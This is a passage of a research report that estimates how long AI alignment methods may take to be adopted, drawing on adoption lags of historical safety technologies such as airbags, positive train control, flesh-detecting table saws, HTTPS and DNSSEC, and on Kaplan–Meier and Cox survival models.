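A law can compel adoption, but how much it shortens the lag depends on the end event. In 2015 the institute estimated the effect of a government requirement for various safety features from model year 2016. For some features, the requirement would bring forward the date at which 95 percent of registered vehicles had them by as much as six years. Front crash prevention, which includes collision warnings and automatic braking, first appeared in the United States in 2000. The institute expected it to reach 95 percent in 2045 without a requirement and in about 2039 with one, which would cut the lag from 45 years to 39, or by 13 percent.

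The estimate comes from a model of the fleet, since no such requirement took effect. The gain is small because old cars stay on the road for so long. The change in new cars would have been much larger, since front crash prevention was standard on only 4 percent of series in model year 2014 and the law would have put it on every new car two years later. The figure of "up to six years" mostly reflects how long cars last, so it doesn't transfer directly to AI. When developers run models on their own servers, the decision to adopt accounts for more of the delay, so a law could remove a larger share of it.

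But somebody has to pass the law first. Gwern distinguishes regulatory delay, the wait for permission to use a technology that already works, from regulatory lag, the time between a technology becoming feasible and the government reacting to it. He estimates the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

These are rough figures from three hand-picked cases, and the end events vary. The self-driving car lag is measured from a successful desert race in 2005 to a Nevada law in 2011. Google had lobbied for that law, which allowed the cars onto the road rather than imposing a safety device on an unwilling industry. The hacking lag is measured from telephone fraud in the mid-1960s. Congress passed the main American laws about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s, so a figure of 30 years requires a later end event,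 such as serious enforcement. Trading had no American legislation when Gwern wrote, so its lag was right-censored. The notes also describe software, and AI in particular, as mostly unregulated. That is less true since the European Union passed its AI Act, and amending an existing law may take less time than writing the first one.

A simple formula keeps the effect of a mandate separate from the wait for it:

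$$L = \min(V,\ D + C)$$

$V$ is the lag if companies adopt voluntarily, $D$ is the time until a law passes, and $C$ is the time the law gives companies to comply. Suppose a law takes six years to pass and allows three more for compliance. It speeds up adoption by 11 years if companies would otherwise have taken 20, but doesn't speed it up at all if they would have taken eight.

Voluntary adoption and legal mandates affect each other. Companies may adopt a technology early because they expect a law, and legislators may find it easiest to require what most companies already do, as seems to have happened with stability control. Comparing the average adoption lag of mandated technologies with that of other technologies therefore won't show the effect of mandates. For each past case, a forecaster should record how widely the technology had been adopted when the law was proposed and when it took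 effect. Cases in which a law forced adoption are relevant to an alignment method only to the extent that a similar law is likely.

### Pressure and inconvenience

One model combines most of these features. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops alignment techniques in the hope that AI companies will use them, took questions on the EA Forum. A reader asked the staff to imagine that it was 2035 and that the companies had ignored good, cheap alignment tools. Buck Shlegeris (2021), then Redwood's chief technology officer, replied in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* that a company builds aligned models if the pressure on it to use reliable alignment techniques outweighs the inconvenience of using them.

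The pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. A technique can be very inconvenient even if it doesn't reduce performance. Shlegeris imagines a method that requires engineers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language with few machine-learning tools. Other methods might be more complicated, or depend on work that the company is bad at or dislikes. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers avoid dealing with human labelers because it is annoying, and so underuse techniques that need them.

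If pressure $P$ and inconvenience $I$ change over time, the lag for one company is the time until $P$ first exceeds $I$. An accident that makes the news raises $P$ for a while, and a law raises it abruptly. A published recipe or an engineer who has done the job before lowers $I$. Redwood concentrated on lowering $I$ by trying techniques out at small scale and solving the practical problems first. Each company has its own $P$ and $I$, so adoption by three leading developers happens when $P$ exceeds $I$ at the third company to reach that point.

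Shlegeris would have been surprised if companies rejected an easy technique because they didn't care, and thought it more plausible that they would care somewhat but find a technique too inconvenient. In the same session, Shlegeris guessed that perhaps 30 percent of the risk from AI accidents comes from situations where researchers have more or less solved the alignment problem but companies don't use the solution.

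The model is a good checklist for comparing cases, but it can't produce a forecast by itself. Nobody has units for pressure or inconvenience, and any outcome can be explained afterwards by saying the pressure must have been too low. The model also isn't based on a historical record. When the same reader asked about the role of governance and for historical examples, Shlegeris admitted to having no good answer.

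### Scoring four classes

The table shows how closely four candidate classes match a typical alignment method, with 2 for a close match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a poor match. We assume that about six developers could adopt the method, that it would burden them somewhat and mainly protect other people, and that it would run on their own servers. We also assume that not having it would cause some failures that nobody notices, and that no law requires it by name.

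| Feature | Consumer devices | Equipment of transport operators | Software security measures | Earlier machine-learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Who pays and who benefits | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Replacement of old units | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Visibility of failures | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Legal compulsion | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Consumer devices, such as stability control, are poor comparisons mainly because the buyer is usually the person protected. Transport operators are a better match because they pay to protect other people. A railway buys better brakes to protect its passengers and workers, much as an AI developer would pay to protect the public. But railways have to refit old equipment, everyone can see a train crash, and governments have often ended up forcing railways to act.

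Software security scores well because the organization that deploys a measure often protects somebody else, and because a break-in can go unnoticed for months. It scores only 1 for the number of adopters, which ranges from a few large providers to millions of website owners. Earlier machine-learning methods, such as dropout, are adopted by the same kinds of company as alignment methods and through the same training process. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorize its examples. But a developer that uses dropout gets a better model for itself and can see the improvement in its test results, so the adoption lags for these methods are probably too short to use as estimates for a method that mainly protects others.

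The totals assume that every feature has equal weight. If the number of adopters and the replacement of old units count double, software security and machine-learning methods tie at 10. If who pays and who benefits counts double instead, software security leads 10 to 6, and transport operators rise to 5. Since nobody has measured the right weights, a forecaster should collect adoption lags for both leading classes and report them separately. Transport operators are worth including as a check because they show how long companies may resist paying for other people's safety.

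A class with a high score can still contain dissimilar cases. SSH, an encrypted way to log in to a remote computer, did everything the older program telnet did and largely replaced it. Encrypted file transfer offered similar benefits but spread much less. Any class broad enough to contain both will have a wide range of adoption lags, and the forecaster should keep that range.

The scores are judgments, and other people would score some cases differently. Anyone who already knows that safety devices take decades to spread through the car fleet can't score consumer devices blind. It would be better to give the blank table to several people who understand the technologies but haven't seen the dates, and to publish all their answers.

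## How long safety technologies have taken

Most of the technologies in the table below took one to three decades to go from a first working version to majority adoption. Ten are physical devices and four are software. Three had not reached a majority when last measured, so their lags are minimums, marked with a plus sign.

The lag is the time from the first working version to majority adoption. These are the closest available matches in these histories to the start and end points recommended for an alignment method. A year marked "c." could be off by two or three years, and a dash means no date is established. The legal date is the final deadline for compliance, in the United States unless the table names another country. For the older devices, the starting years are those historians usually give, although several inventors were often working on the same idea at once.

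| Technology | First working version | First deployment | Majority adoption | Legal requirement | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner's safety lamp | 1815 | 1816 | — | 1872 (Britain, gassy workings) | — |
| Railway air brakes | 1869 | 1869 | c. 1899 (US rail cars) | 1900 | 30 |
| Automatic couplers | 1873 | — | c. 1897 (US rail cars) | 1900 | 24 |
| Three-point seat belts | 1958 | 1959 | 1973 (new US cars) | 1973 | 15 |
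| Airbags | c. 1968 | 1973 | c. 1992 (new US cars) | 1997 | 24 |
| Household smoke alarms | 1965 | c. 1970 | c. 1980 (US homes) | no national law | 15 |
| Ground-proximity warning | c. 1968 | c. 1972 | 1975 (large US airliners) | 1975 | 7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | c. 1981 | — | c. 1992 (large US airliners) | 1993 | 11 |
| Positive train control | c. 1987 | 2000 | c. 2018 (US track that needs it by law) | 2020 | 31 |
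| Flesh-detecting table saws | 1999 | 2004 | not by 2023 | none | 24+ |
| Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) | 1994 | 1995 | 2016 (page loads) | no general law | 22 |
| Signed domain-name records (DNSSEC) | 1997 | 2005 | not by 2026 (domains) | no general law | 29+ |
| Memory-address randomization | 2001 | 2003 | c. 2008 (new PCs) | none | 7 |
| Memory-safe languages for systems software | 2015 | 2016 | not by 2024 | none | 9+ |

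### Mines, railways, homes and aircraft

After an explosion at Felling colliery in northeast England killed 92 people in 1812, the chemist Humphry Davy developed a safety lamp in late 1815. He surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which kept it from igniting gas outside the lamp. Miners tried the lamp underground within weeks, in January 1816, and pits in the region took it up quickly, though nobody counted the lamps. Many miners kept using candles, which gave more light. In 1872 a British law required locked safety lamps near places where gas was likely to build up. Owners also used the lamp to open seams that had been too gassy to work. In 1835 a parliamentary committee found that more miners had died in Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years after the lamp arrived than in the 18 years before.

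Railways were slower, partly because they exchanged freight cars with one another. George Westinghouse's air brake let the driver brake every car at once, replacing brakemen who climbed along the roofs. Passenger lines adopted it in the 1870s. On a freight train, a car's air brake worked only if every car ahead of it could pass the air along. In trials in 1886, the brake also stopped long trains so unevenly that Westinghouse had to redesign the valve. Eli Janney's automatic coupler, which spared workers from standing between moving cars, competed with hundreds of other designs until a trade association backed it in 1887. In 1893 Congress required railways to adopt both devices by 1898, and regulators later extended the deadline to 1900.

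Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt for Volvo, which let other carmakers use the patent for free. The table's 15-year lag is based on cars that had the belt, and it more than doubles if the forecaster counts people who wore it. Fewer than one in six American drivers wore a belt in the early 1980s, before New York passed the first state law requiring it. Use passed 50% in the early 1990s and is now about 90%.

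Smoke alarms also took 15 years, without a national law. Duane Pearsall's company developed a battery-powered alarm in 1965, and once mass production made alarms cheap, ownership rose from about a fifth of American homes in 1977 to half in 1980 and three quarters by the mid-1980s. State laws and building codes helped. A household could also make itself safer right away by installing one alarm, whether or not its neighbors had one. Almost every American home now has an alarm, though many have dead or missing batteries.

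Ground-proximity warning, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, was adopted faster than any other physical technology in this report. Don Bateman, an engineer at a Boeing supplier, developed it in the late 1960s. A few airlines had begun installing it when a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Within weeks, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to install the device by December 1975.

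Collision avoidance took longer. Engineers began serious work on it after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but the systems weren't practical until most aircraft carried transponders, radios that report an aircraft's position when queried. The aviation regulator chose a design in 1981. After a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, Congress made the system compulsory, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. The lag is 11 years from the working design and 36 from the Grand Canyon collision.

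Memory-safe languages prevent a program from reading or overwriting memory that it shouldn't touch, a mistake behind many serious security flaws. Java and other languages have done this for decades, but programmers seldom use them for operating systems and browsers, where speed matters most. The table therefore measures the lag from 2015, when Rust, a language that suits such software, had its first stable release. The Firefox browser included some Rust code a year later. Google reported that Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version of its phone system in which most of the new code was memory-safe. The old code is still there, and in February 2024 the White House was still urging software makers to switch. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of all systems software is memory-safe.

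### A fast case: memory-address randomization

Many software attacks exploit a bug to make a program jump to particular code in memory, so the attacker needs to know where that code is. Address randomization puts it somewhere different each time, and a wrong guess usually just crashes the program. PaX, a project that hardened the Linux operating system against attack, released a working version in 2001.

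OpenBSD, a small, security-focused operating system, turned randomization on by default in 2003. Linux added a basic form in 2005. Microsoft had made security a priority in 2002, and a series of damaging worms soon made the need obvious. But Windows did not get randomization until Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. Much of the delay was because Vista was years late. Most new PCs came with Vista by about 2008, but about half of the PCs in use in 2011 still ran its predecessor, Windows XP.

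A single company brought randomization to most of the world's PCs without being required to by law and without having to wait for rivals, website owners or users. Randomization also slowed programs only slightly and changed nothing that users could see.

This case is the closest in the table to adoption by three leading AI developers. Linux, Windows and Mac OS X all had some form of memory randomization by October 2007, six years after PaX introduced it. But Apple's first version randomized the location of only part of each program's memory and wasn't completed until 2011, which makes the lag ten years. Windows randomized only programs whose makers had opted in, and many took years to do so.

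### A slow case: airbags

John Hetrick applied for an American patent on an airbag in 1952, but nobody could yet detect a crash and fill a bag within a few hundredths of a second. Better sensors and inflators made working prototypes possible in the late 1960s. General Motors began selling cars with airbags in 1973 and offered them as an option on several of its larger models, but it sold only about 10,000 and stopped after the 1976 model year.

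Political disputes took up most of the next eight years. The government had first proposed requiring automatic protection, which works without the occupant doing anything, in 1969. In 1974 carmakers complied with a related rule by building cars that would not start until the front occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated this, and Congress banned the requirement within the year. One transportation secretary postponed an airbag rule in 1976, the next ordered automatic protection from the 1982 model year, and the Reagan administration canceled that order in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not properly justified the cancellation.

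A 1984 rule ended the standoff by phasing in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but it let carmakers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves. Many chose the belts, which were cheaper but annoyed many drivers. Mercedes was already selling airbags, and in 1988 Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had long opposed them, began making them standard. When Congress required airbags specifically in 1991, nearly half of new cars already had one for the driver.

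If the lag starts with Hetrick's airbag patent, it is 40 years rather than 24, and the extra 16 years were spent on an engineering problem. Airbags were good enough to sell after 1973 but still took 19 years to reach half of new cars. Early airbags also inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults, so carmakers who had called for caution in the 1970s were right about one of the risks. In the late 1990s, regulators allowed carmakers to make airbags that inflated less forcefully.

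### An accident and a deadline: positive train control

Positive train control combines radio, position tracking and a computer on the locomotive to stop a train that is about to run a red signal or take a curve too fast. Federal accident investigators began calling for such automatic control after two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Burlington Northern tested a working system in Minnesota in the late 1980s, then dropped it because the savings did not justify the cost. Amtrak started using one on part of its Northeast Corridor in 2000, but most railroads waited. Government studies kept finding that the system would cost far more than the accidents it prevented.

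On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A law requiring positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals took effect 34 days later. Investigators had recommended the technology 39 years earlier, but their recommendation had not been enough to make it mandatory.

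The law gave railroads until the end of 2015, and they missed that deadline by five years. They had to map the track, equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies, get permission for antennas, and make each railroad's locomotives work on other railroads' track. In May 2015, a train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia where the system was not yet switched on, killing eight people. When the railroads warned that they would stop running trains rather than break the law, Congress extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. The railroads finished in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track.

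The accident ended the argument about whether to pay, but installation still took 12 years. After the 1974 crash, airlines had needed only one year to install ground-proximity warning systems, because each airplane's system worked on its own.

### A stalled case: flesh-detecting table saws

In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, built a table saw that can distinguish skin from wood. It applies a small voltage to the blade and detects the change when skin touches it. A brake then jams a block of aluminum into the blade, stopping it in under five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut instead of an amputation. Adler (2017) writes in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass spent several years trying to license the system to saw makers. None agreed, so Gass and two colleagues founded SawStop,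 which began selling its own saws in November 2004.

The two sides explain the failure differently. Manufacturers say SawStop asked for too much. According to *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, published by their trade group, the Power Tool Institute, SawStop wanted 8 percent of the retail price of every saw with the technology, along with other onerous terms. SawStop also had less reason to help competitors once it was making saws itself. ToolGuyd's *Companies allege SawStop refused to license safety tech* quotes a 2011 letter in which Gass told the saw maker Grizzly that, if it was serious about a license, it should encourage the government to adopt new performance standards for table saws.

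Bosch developed its own safety saw, the REAXX. SawStop, which sold a competing saw designed to prevent amputations, filed a patent complaint in July 2015, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the REAXX.

The industry did adopt a cheaper measure. From January 2010 its voluntary standard called for an improved plastic guard over the blade. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) estimates that hospital emergency departments treated 30,100 people for blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, so the new guards made no visible difference to the total. Users often take a guard off to see the blade or make certain cuts. In the trade group's sample of accidents, more than half of the injured people whose saws came with the new guard had removed it. In 2015 and 2016, the body that writes the voluntary standard rejected proposals to require active protection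 like Gass's. Adler blames the manufacturers, who voted overwhelmingly against them.

The remaining route was a mandatory government standard. Gass and colleagues had petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for one in April 2003, before they had sold any saws. The commission took its first formal step in October 2011, proposed a rule in May 2017 and revised the proposal in November 2023, when it expected the rule to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

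CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* lists the table saw rule among proposals dropped under new priorities, which rule out measures that add needless cost or reduce competition. Earlier in September the Federal Trade Commission had objected to making every manufacturer use one company's patented technology, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. The proposed rule limited the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe moved into the blade at one meter per second, but it did not name a technology. By 2023 two of SawStop's patents had expired and the Felder Group offered a different system, but only on saws that cost more than $25,000. The worry about a monopoly was therefore reasonable but becoming less so.

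There is no public figure for the share of new table saws that detect flesh. Woodworker's Journal's *SawStop Reaches 50,000-Shipped Milestone* offers a rough guide. Manufacturers shipped at least 429,000 table saws to the American market every year from 2002 to 2017, and SawStop's first 50,000, sold over several years, equal about 12 percent of shipments in the slowest of those years. Price is one obvious reason for the slow uptake. In 2023 the cheapest SawStop cost $900, while basic bench saws, which make up nearly four fifths of sales, started at $129.

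This case counts against the idea that people quickly buy devices for their own protection. Adler argues that buyers know a blade can cut them but underestimate how easily a board can pull a hand into it. The person who pays for the brake also doesn't bear the whole cost of an injury. Adler estimates that other people pay about $1 billion of the roughly $4 billion annual cost of blade injuries, through insurance premiums and taxes.

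### HTTPS and DNSSEC

Software safety measures don't always spread quickly, even when nobody has to build or replace anything. HTTPS and DNSSEC both date from the mid-1990s, are free to copy, and help ensure that someone who types in a web address reaches the right website. HTTPS now covers nearly all page loads, but DNSSEC covers about one domain in fourteen.

The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. According to APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), a researcher reported in 1990 that an attacker could plant false addresses in the copies of its records that networks keep, and users would have no way to notice. Internet engineers drafted a remedy, DNSSEC, in February 1994 and published it as a proposed standard in January 1997. DNSSEC attaches a digital signature to each record. Software checks the signature with a key that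 the level above has signed, so verifying example.com depends on .com, which depends on the root of the whole system.

Netscape, which made the leading early web browser, released a different approach, HTTPS, in 1995. The browser gets a certificate from the website and then encrypts the connection. In the certificate, a company that browsers trust confirms that the site controls its name. An attacker who sends the user to the wrong computer can't produce a valid certificate for the right name, so the browser doesn't need to trust the phone book.

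HTTPS also spread slowly. After twenty years it covered only 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues blame the process of getting a certificate. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, and install the certificate, which often took more than an hour, and repeat the process when the certificate expired. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of the certificates on web servers were correctly configured.

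Two groups set out in 2012 to automate this work and began working together in May 2013. Their nonprofit service, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in December 2015 and offered free certificates. A program on the website's server requests, installs and renews them automatically. By January 2019, the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, on a budget of about $3 million a year.

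On one day in October 2016, Firefox users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS for the first time, according to a Let's Encrypt announcement reproduced in Hunt's *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point*. The share in Chrome reached 95 to 99 percent by about 2020, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has barely moved since. Much of the rest is traffic to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are still hard to get. Excluding private addresses, the share is nearly 97 percent on Linux and 98 percent or more on Windows, Android and Mac. Thompson and colleagues announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users before opening a public site without HTTPS.

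Free certificates were one of several causes of the growth in HTTPS. HTTPS already accounted for 38 percent of Firefox page loads in October 2015, two months before Let's Encrypt opened, according to BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic*. The digital rights group EFF, which helped create the service, also credits faster servers, news about government surveillance, and pressure from governments, industry and browser makers. In 2014, Google began to favor HTTPS sites slightly in its search results. This sequence suggests that many site owners already had reasons to switch, and that cheaper and easier certificates let far more of them do so.

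DNSSEC had no such period of growth. Engineers reworked the standard in 2005, Sweden signed its national domain the same year, and the root followed in 2010. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, cites estimates that more than 90 percent of top-level domains are now signed, but fewer than 10 percent of the domains below them are. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts signature checking at 36 percent in 2025 and domains with a complete chain of signatures at 7 percent. CircleID points out that only the 7 percent figure reflects domain owners' choices, since internet providers usually decide whether their customers' software checks signatures.

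Protection requires both a signed domain and a check of its signature, so it is rarer than either. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) repeats data from Cloudflare, whose public lookup service answers queries worldwide. In September 2026, about 10 percent of those queries were for signed domains, up from about 3 percent in 2024, but only 0.54 percent of queries were protected end to end.

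One explanation for the difference is that a shop that installs HTTPS immediately protects its own customers' card numbers, because their browsers already support it. A shop that signs its domain benefits only if its customers' providers check signatures, and a provider that checks them benefits only if many domains have signed. Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part II* describes this as a trap in which neither side has much reason to go first, as in Ozment and Schechter's tipping-point model.

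HTTPS has also removed most of the benefit of DNSSEC. A site that wants real security has to use HTTPS anyway, and then a false domain record can stop visitors from reaching the site but can't trick them into trusting a fake one. In 2012 engineers proposed storing the keys for HTTPS in signed domain records, which would have made the two systems work together and the certificate sellers unnecessary. APNIC thinks this might have succeeded in the mid-1990s, but by the time it was ready the existing certificates were too well established. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple do not sign their most heavily used domains.

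Mistakes also do more damage with DNSSEC. An expired or mistyped signature makes a website unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures, and users blame whoever made the last change. Browser makers have been especially cautious. When Chrome's developers tested an unusual type of domain record some years ago, 4 to 5 percent of users could not receive it, probably because equipment on their networks blocked it. According to Educated Guesswork, even a failure rate well below 1 percent is too high for a browser.

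Lewis, who helped to design DNSSEC, accepts that the economics are bad but also blames the design. In the 1990s the designers didn't trust computers on the network to hold secret keys, so they required operators to prepare every signature in advance, including those for the answer that a name does not exist. This made the system complicated. The designers tested it in workshops for years, but many attendees could write their own software, so the designers underestimated how hard it would be for everyone else. They also expected individual domains to sign first and the root perhaps last, but the opposite happened.

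Differences between countries help separate these explanations. According to Educated Guesswork, around 2022 about 53 percent of Swedish domains and nearly a third of Swiss ones were signed, compared with 2.8 percent of .com. The technology is the same in all three, so complexity alone can't explain why .com's rate is so low. Sweden's rate is probably high because companies were paid to sign their customers' domains. Several national registries, including the Swedish and Swiss ones, have since automated the exchange of keys, much as Let's Encrypt automated certificates. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, must approve automation for .com, which accounts for 42 percent of all domains. If it does, .com will be a good test of whether convenience is enough when the benefit to the adopter is small.

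Neither software measure spread quickly. HTTPS took 22 years to reach half of page loads, about as long as automatic couplers took to reach half of American rail cars. Being software did speed up the later part of adoption. Once certificates were free and automatic, HTTPS went from under half of page loads to nearly all of them in about five years, whereas the institute expects stability control to take 19 years to go from half of registered cars to 95 percent.

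### The range, median and quartiles

Thirteen of the fourteen cases have a lag, since nobody knows when most miners had safety lamps. When the lags are sorted from shortest to longest, the fourth is the lower quartile, the seventh is the median and the tenth is the upper quartile. Some of these figures are ranges because some cases are right-censored. For instance, the median of all the cases is 22 years if memory-safe languages reach a majority within 22 years, and 24 if they take longer than 24 or never reach one.

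| Cases | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 7 | 11 to 15 | 22 to 24 | 24 to 31 | at least 31 |
| 9 physical | 7 | 15 | 24 | 24 to 30 | at least 31 |
| 4 software | 7 | 9 to 18 | at least 16 | at least 24 | at least 29 |

The software row shows mainly that the lags vary widely. Its quartiles fall between cases and so depend on interpolation, and the median software lag could be shorter or longer than the physical one. Two of the four software measures have not reached a majority, compared with one of the nine physical measures.

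Disputed dates affect the overall median less than the individual lags. Starting the airbag's lag in 1952 makes it 40 years long but does not change the median. Measuring seat belt adoption by use rather than installation moves the median to 24 years. The choice of technologies could matter more, because the list is mostly famous devices and would not include an invention that disappeared unnoticed.

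### Patterns that rest on a few cases

Accidents seem to end long waits for safety requirements. A law or order followed within weeks of the 1974 air crash, within 16 months of the Cerritos collision and within five weeks of Chatsworth. These are only three cases, all in passenger transport, where a government agency investigates every major crash and can name the device that would have prevented it. They are also a poor guide to how long compliance takes, because the time from accident to final deadline ranged from 1 to 12 years.

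A few large organizations could install address randomization and ground-proximity warning, the two technologies with the shortest lags, without waiting for others. But having few adopters does not guarantee a short lag. Positive train control has the longest completed lag in the table, even though seven large freight railroads owned most of the American main lines while they were installing it.

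Address randomization, HTTPS and smoke alarms all reached majority adoption without a national law requiring them, and all three were cheap by the time they spread. DNSSEC has not reached majority adoption, even though its software is also free.

A partial substitute may delay adoption of a stronger safety measure. Plastic guards gave saw makers something else to adopt, automatic belts gave carmakers a cheaper way to comply than airbags, and DNSSEC added little protection once sites used HTTPS. The substitutes varied greatly in quality, since HTTPS solved most of the problem while the plastic guards did not measurably reduce injuries.

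## Turning the cases into a probability distribution

The funder needs to know the chance that a new method will be in use by a particular date, which a list of past lags doesn't provide. To calculate it, a forecaster has to estimate what share of technologies are ever adopted, how long the adopted ones typically take, and how much their lags vary. Lists of past cases can distort all three estimates, because people mostly write histories of technologies that caught on.

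### A sample made only of successes

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) studied 13 inventions to find out how soon new low-carbon technologies could reduce emissions. It measured the time from the first laboratory prototype to "widespread commercialisation", defined as the year when the number of units in use first reached 20 percent of its peak. For power stations, it used generating capacity instead of units. The lags ranged from 20 to 69 years, with a median of 32.

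| Group | Lags in years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products that created new markets | cash machines 22, video recorders 27, cathode-ray televisions 44, cars 69 | 35.5 |
| Consumer products that replaced older ones | LCD televisions 20, LED lights 24, lithium-ion batteries 27, mobile phones 29, compact fluorescent bulbs 32 | 27 |
| Electricity generation | nuclear 39, wind 40, gas turbines 46, solar 55 | 43 |

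The car's lag is long mainly because of the definition. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, a record at the time, and had passed a fifth of that number only in 1954, when cars were already common. For products that are still spreading, Gross and colleagues used the current number in use as the peak, which understates the lag if that number keeps growing.

They deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because good data exist mainly for successful ones. Their sample is suitable for studying how long successful technologies take to spread, but not for estimating how many succeed. Suppose inventors produce 20 devices, and ten eventually come into general use, five of them within 20 years. Someone who studies only those ten will find a 50 percent chance of adoption within 20 years. For a new device that could still fail, the chance is five in 20, or 25 percent.

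The list of safety technologies in the previous section has a milder form of this problem, because it includes three unfinished cases but no forgotten inventions.

### Cases that have not finished

LED lights had not reached the threshold. They made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, and Gross and colleagues recorded the lag as the 24 years that had passed so far. The true lag is longer, so the case is right-censored.

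Leaving out cases where adoption is unfinished makes lags look shorter, because the fast cases finish first. Suppose researchers published four methods ten years ago, and developers will take 4, 8, 15 and 25 years to adopt them. Developers have adopted only the first two so far, with an average lag of 6 years, while the average for all four is 13. The problem is worst for recent technologies, which also most resemble AI.

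The standard way to handle unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each one for as long as it was observed. In a hypothetical set of five devices, three reached majority adoption after 5, 8 and 15 years. The other two had not reached it when observation ended, after 12 and 20 years. At each adoption, the forecaster calculates the fraction of devices still under observation that remained unadopted, then multiplies these fractions together.

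| Year | Devices still unadopted and under observation | Adopted that year | Fraction that stayed unadopted | Estimated share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 30% |

As a formula, the share still unadopted at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of adoptions at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of cases still unadopted and under observation just before then. The device that someone watched for 12 years counts in the first two rows and then drops out, since nobody knows what happened to it afterwards. The estimated median is 15 years, the first time at which at least half have been adopted. Dropping the two unfinished devices would give a median of 8 years, and treating them as finished would give 12.

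Even one unfinished case can change the median. Treating the LED lag in the energy sample as "more than 24 years" raises the Kaplan–Meier median from 32 to 39 years. The jump looks large because the estimated share still unadopted after 32 years is 50.8 percent, just over half, and the next lag in the sample is 39 years.

Of the 13 safety technologies with known lags, an estimated 15 percent were adopted within 7 years, 41 percent within 15 and 66 percent within 24. The estimated median lag is 24 years. Dropping the three unfinished cases would lower it to 18.5 years.

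The method assumes that unfinished cases will behave like the others that lasted as long. That may be too optimistic for flesh-detecting saws, now that the American government has withdrawn its proposed rule. The method also cannot distinguish a slow technology from one that will never spread. It puts adoption of the safety technologies at 100 percent after 31 years only because the longest lag on the list, for positive train control, belongs to a finished case. The share of technologies that are ever adopted therefore has to be estimated another way.

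### Letting the odds depend on the technology

A hazard model also handles unfinished cases, and it lets the chance of adoption vary with features of the technology. The hazard is the rate at which adoption happens among cases that have not yet been adopted. In the Cox model, the most common version, it is

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard shared by all technologies, $x_i(t)$ is a feature of technology $i$, such as its price, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature affects the hazard. If a feature is either present or absent, its presence multiplies the hazard by $e^{\beta}$.

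Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018), in *Time to get ready*, applied this model to 15 energy technologies, from steam engines to electric bicycles. They studied the early phase, from the start of regular commercial production until a technology reaches 2.5 percent of its potential market. Bento and Wilson had earlier found that this phase rarely takes less than ten years and took 85 for stationary steam engines.

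The feature most relevant to alignment is whether a technology can replace an older one without new infrastructure or a new market. In the main version of the model, $\beta$ for such substitutes is 1.45, so their hazard is about four times as high. A method that replaces one step of an existing training process might have a similar advantage over one that requires a new process.

The factor of four is not reliable enough to use in a forecast, though. Each technology can leave its early phase only once, so there should be 15 endings, but two thirds of the 1,049 yearly observations are coded as having reached the threshold. The data seem to count every later year as another ending, which would make the results look much more certain than they are. Bento and colleagues also found that the effects of several features changed over time, contrary to the model's assumption, so they advise relying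 only on whether an effect is positive or negative. Some of these directions are surprising too. Large, expensive technologies got through the early phase faster, which the paper attributes to nuclear power and jet aircraft, both of which benefited from the Second World War.

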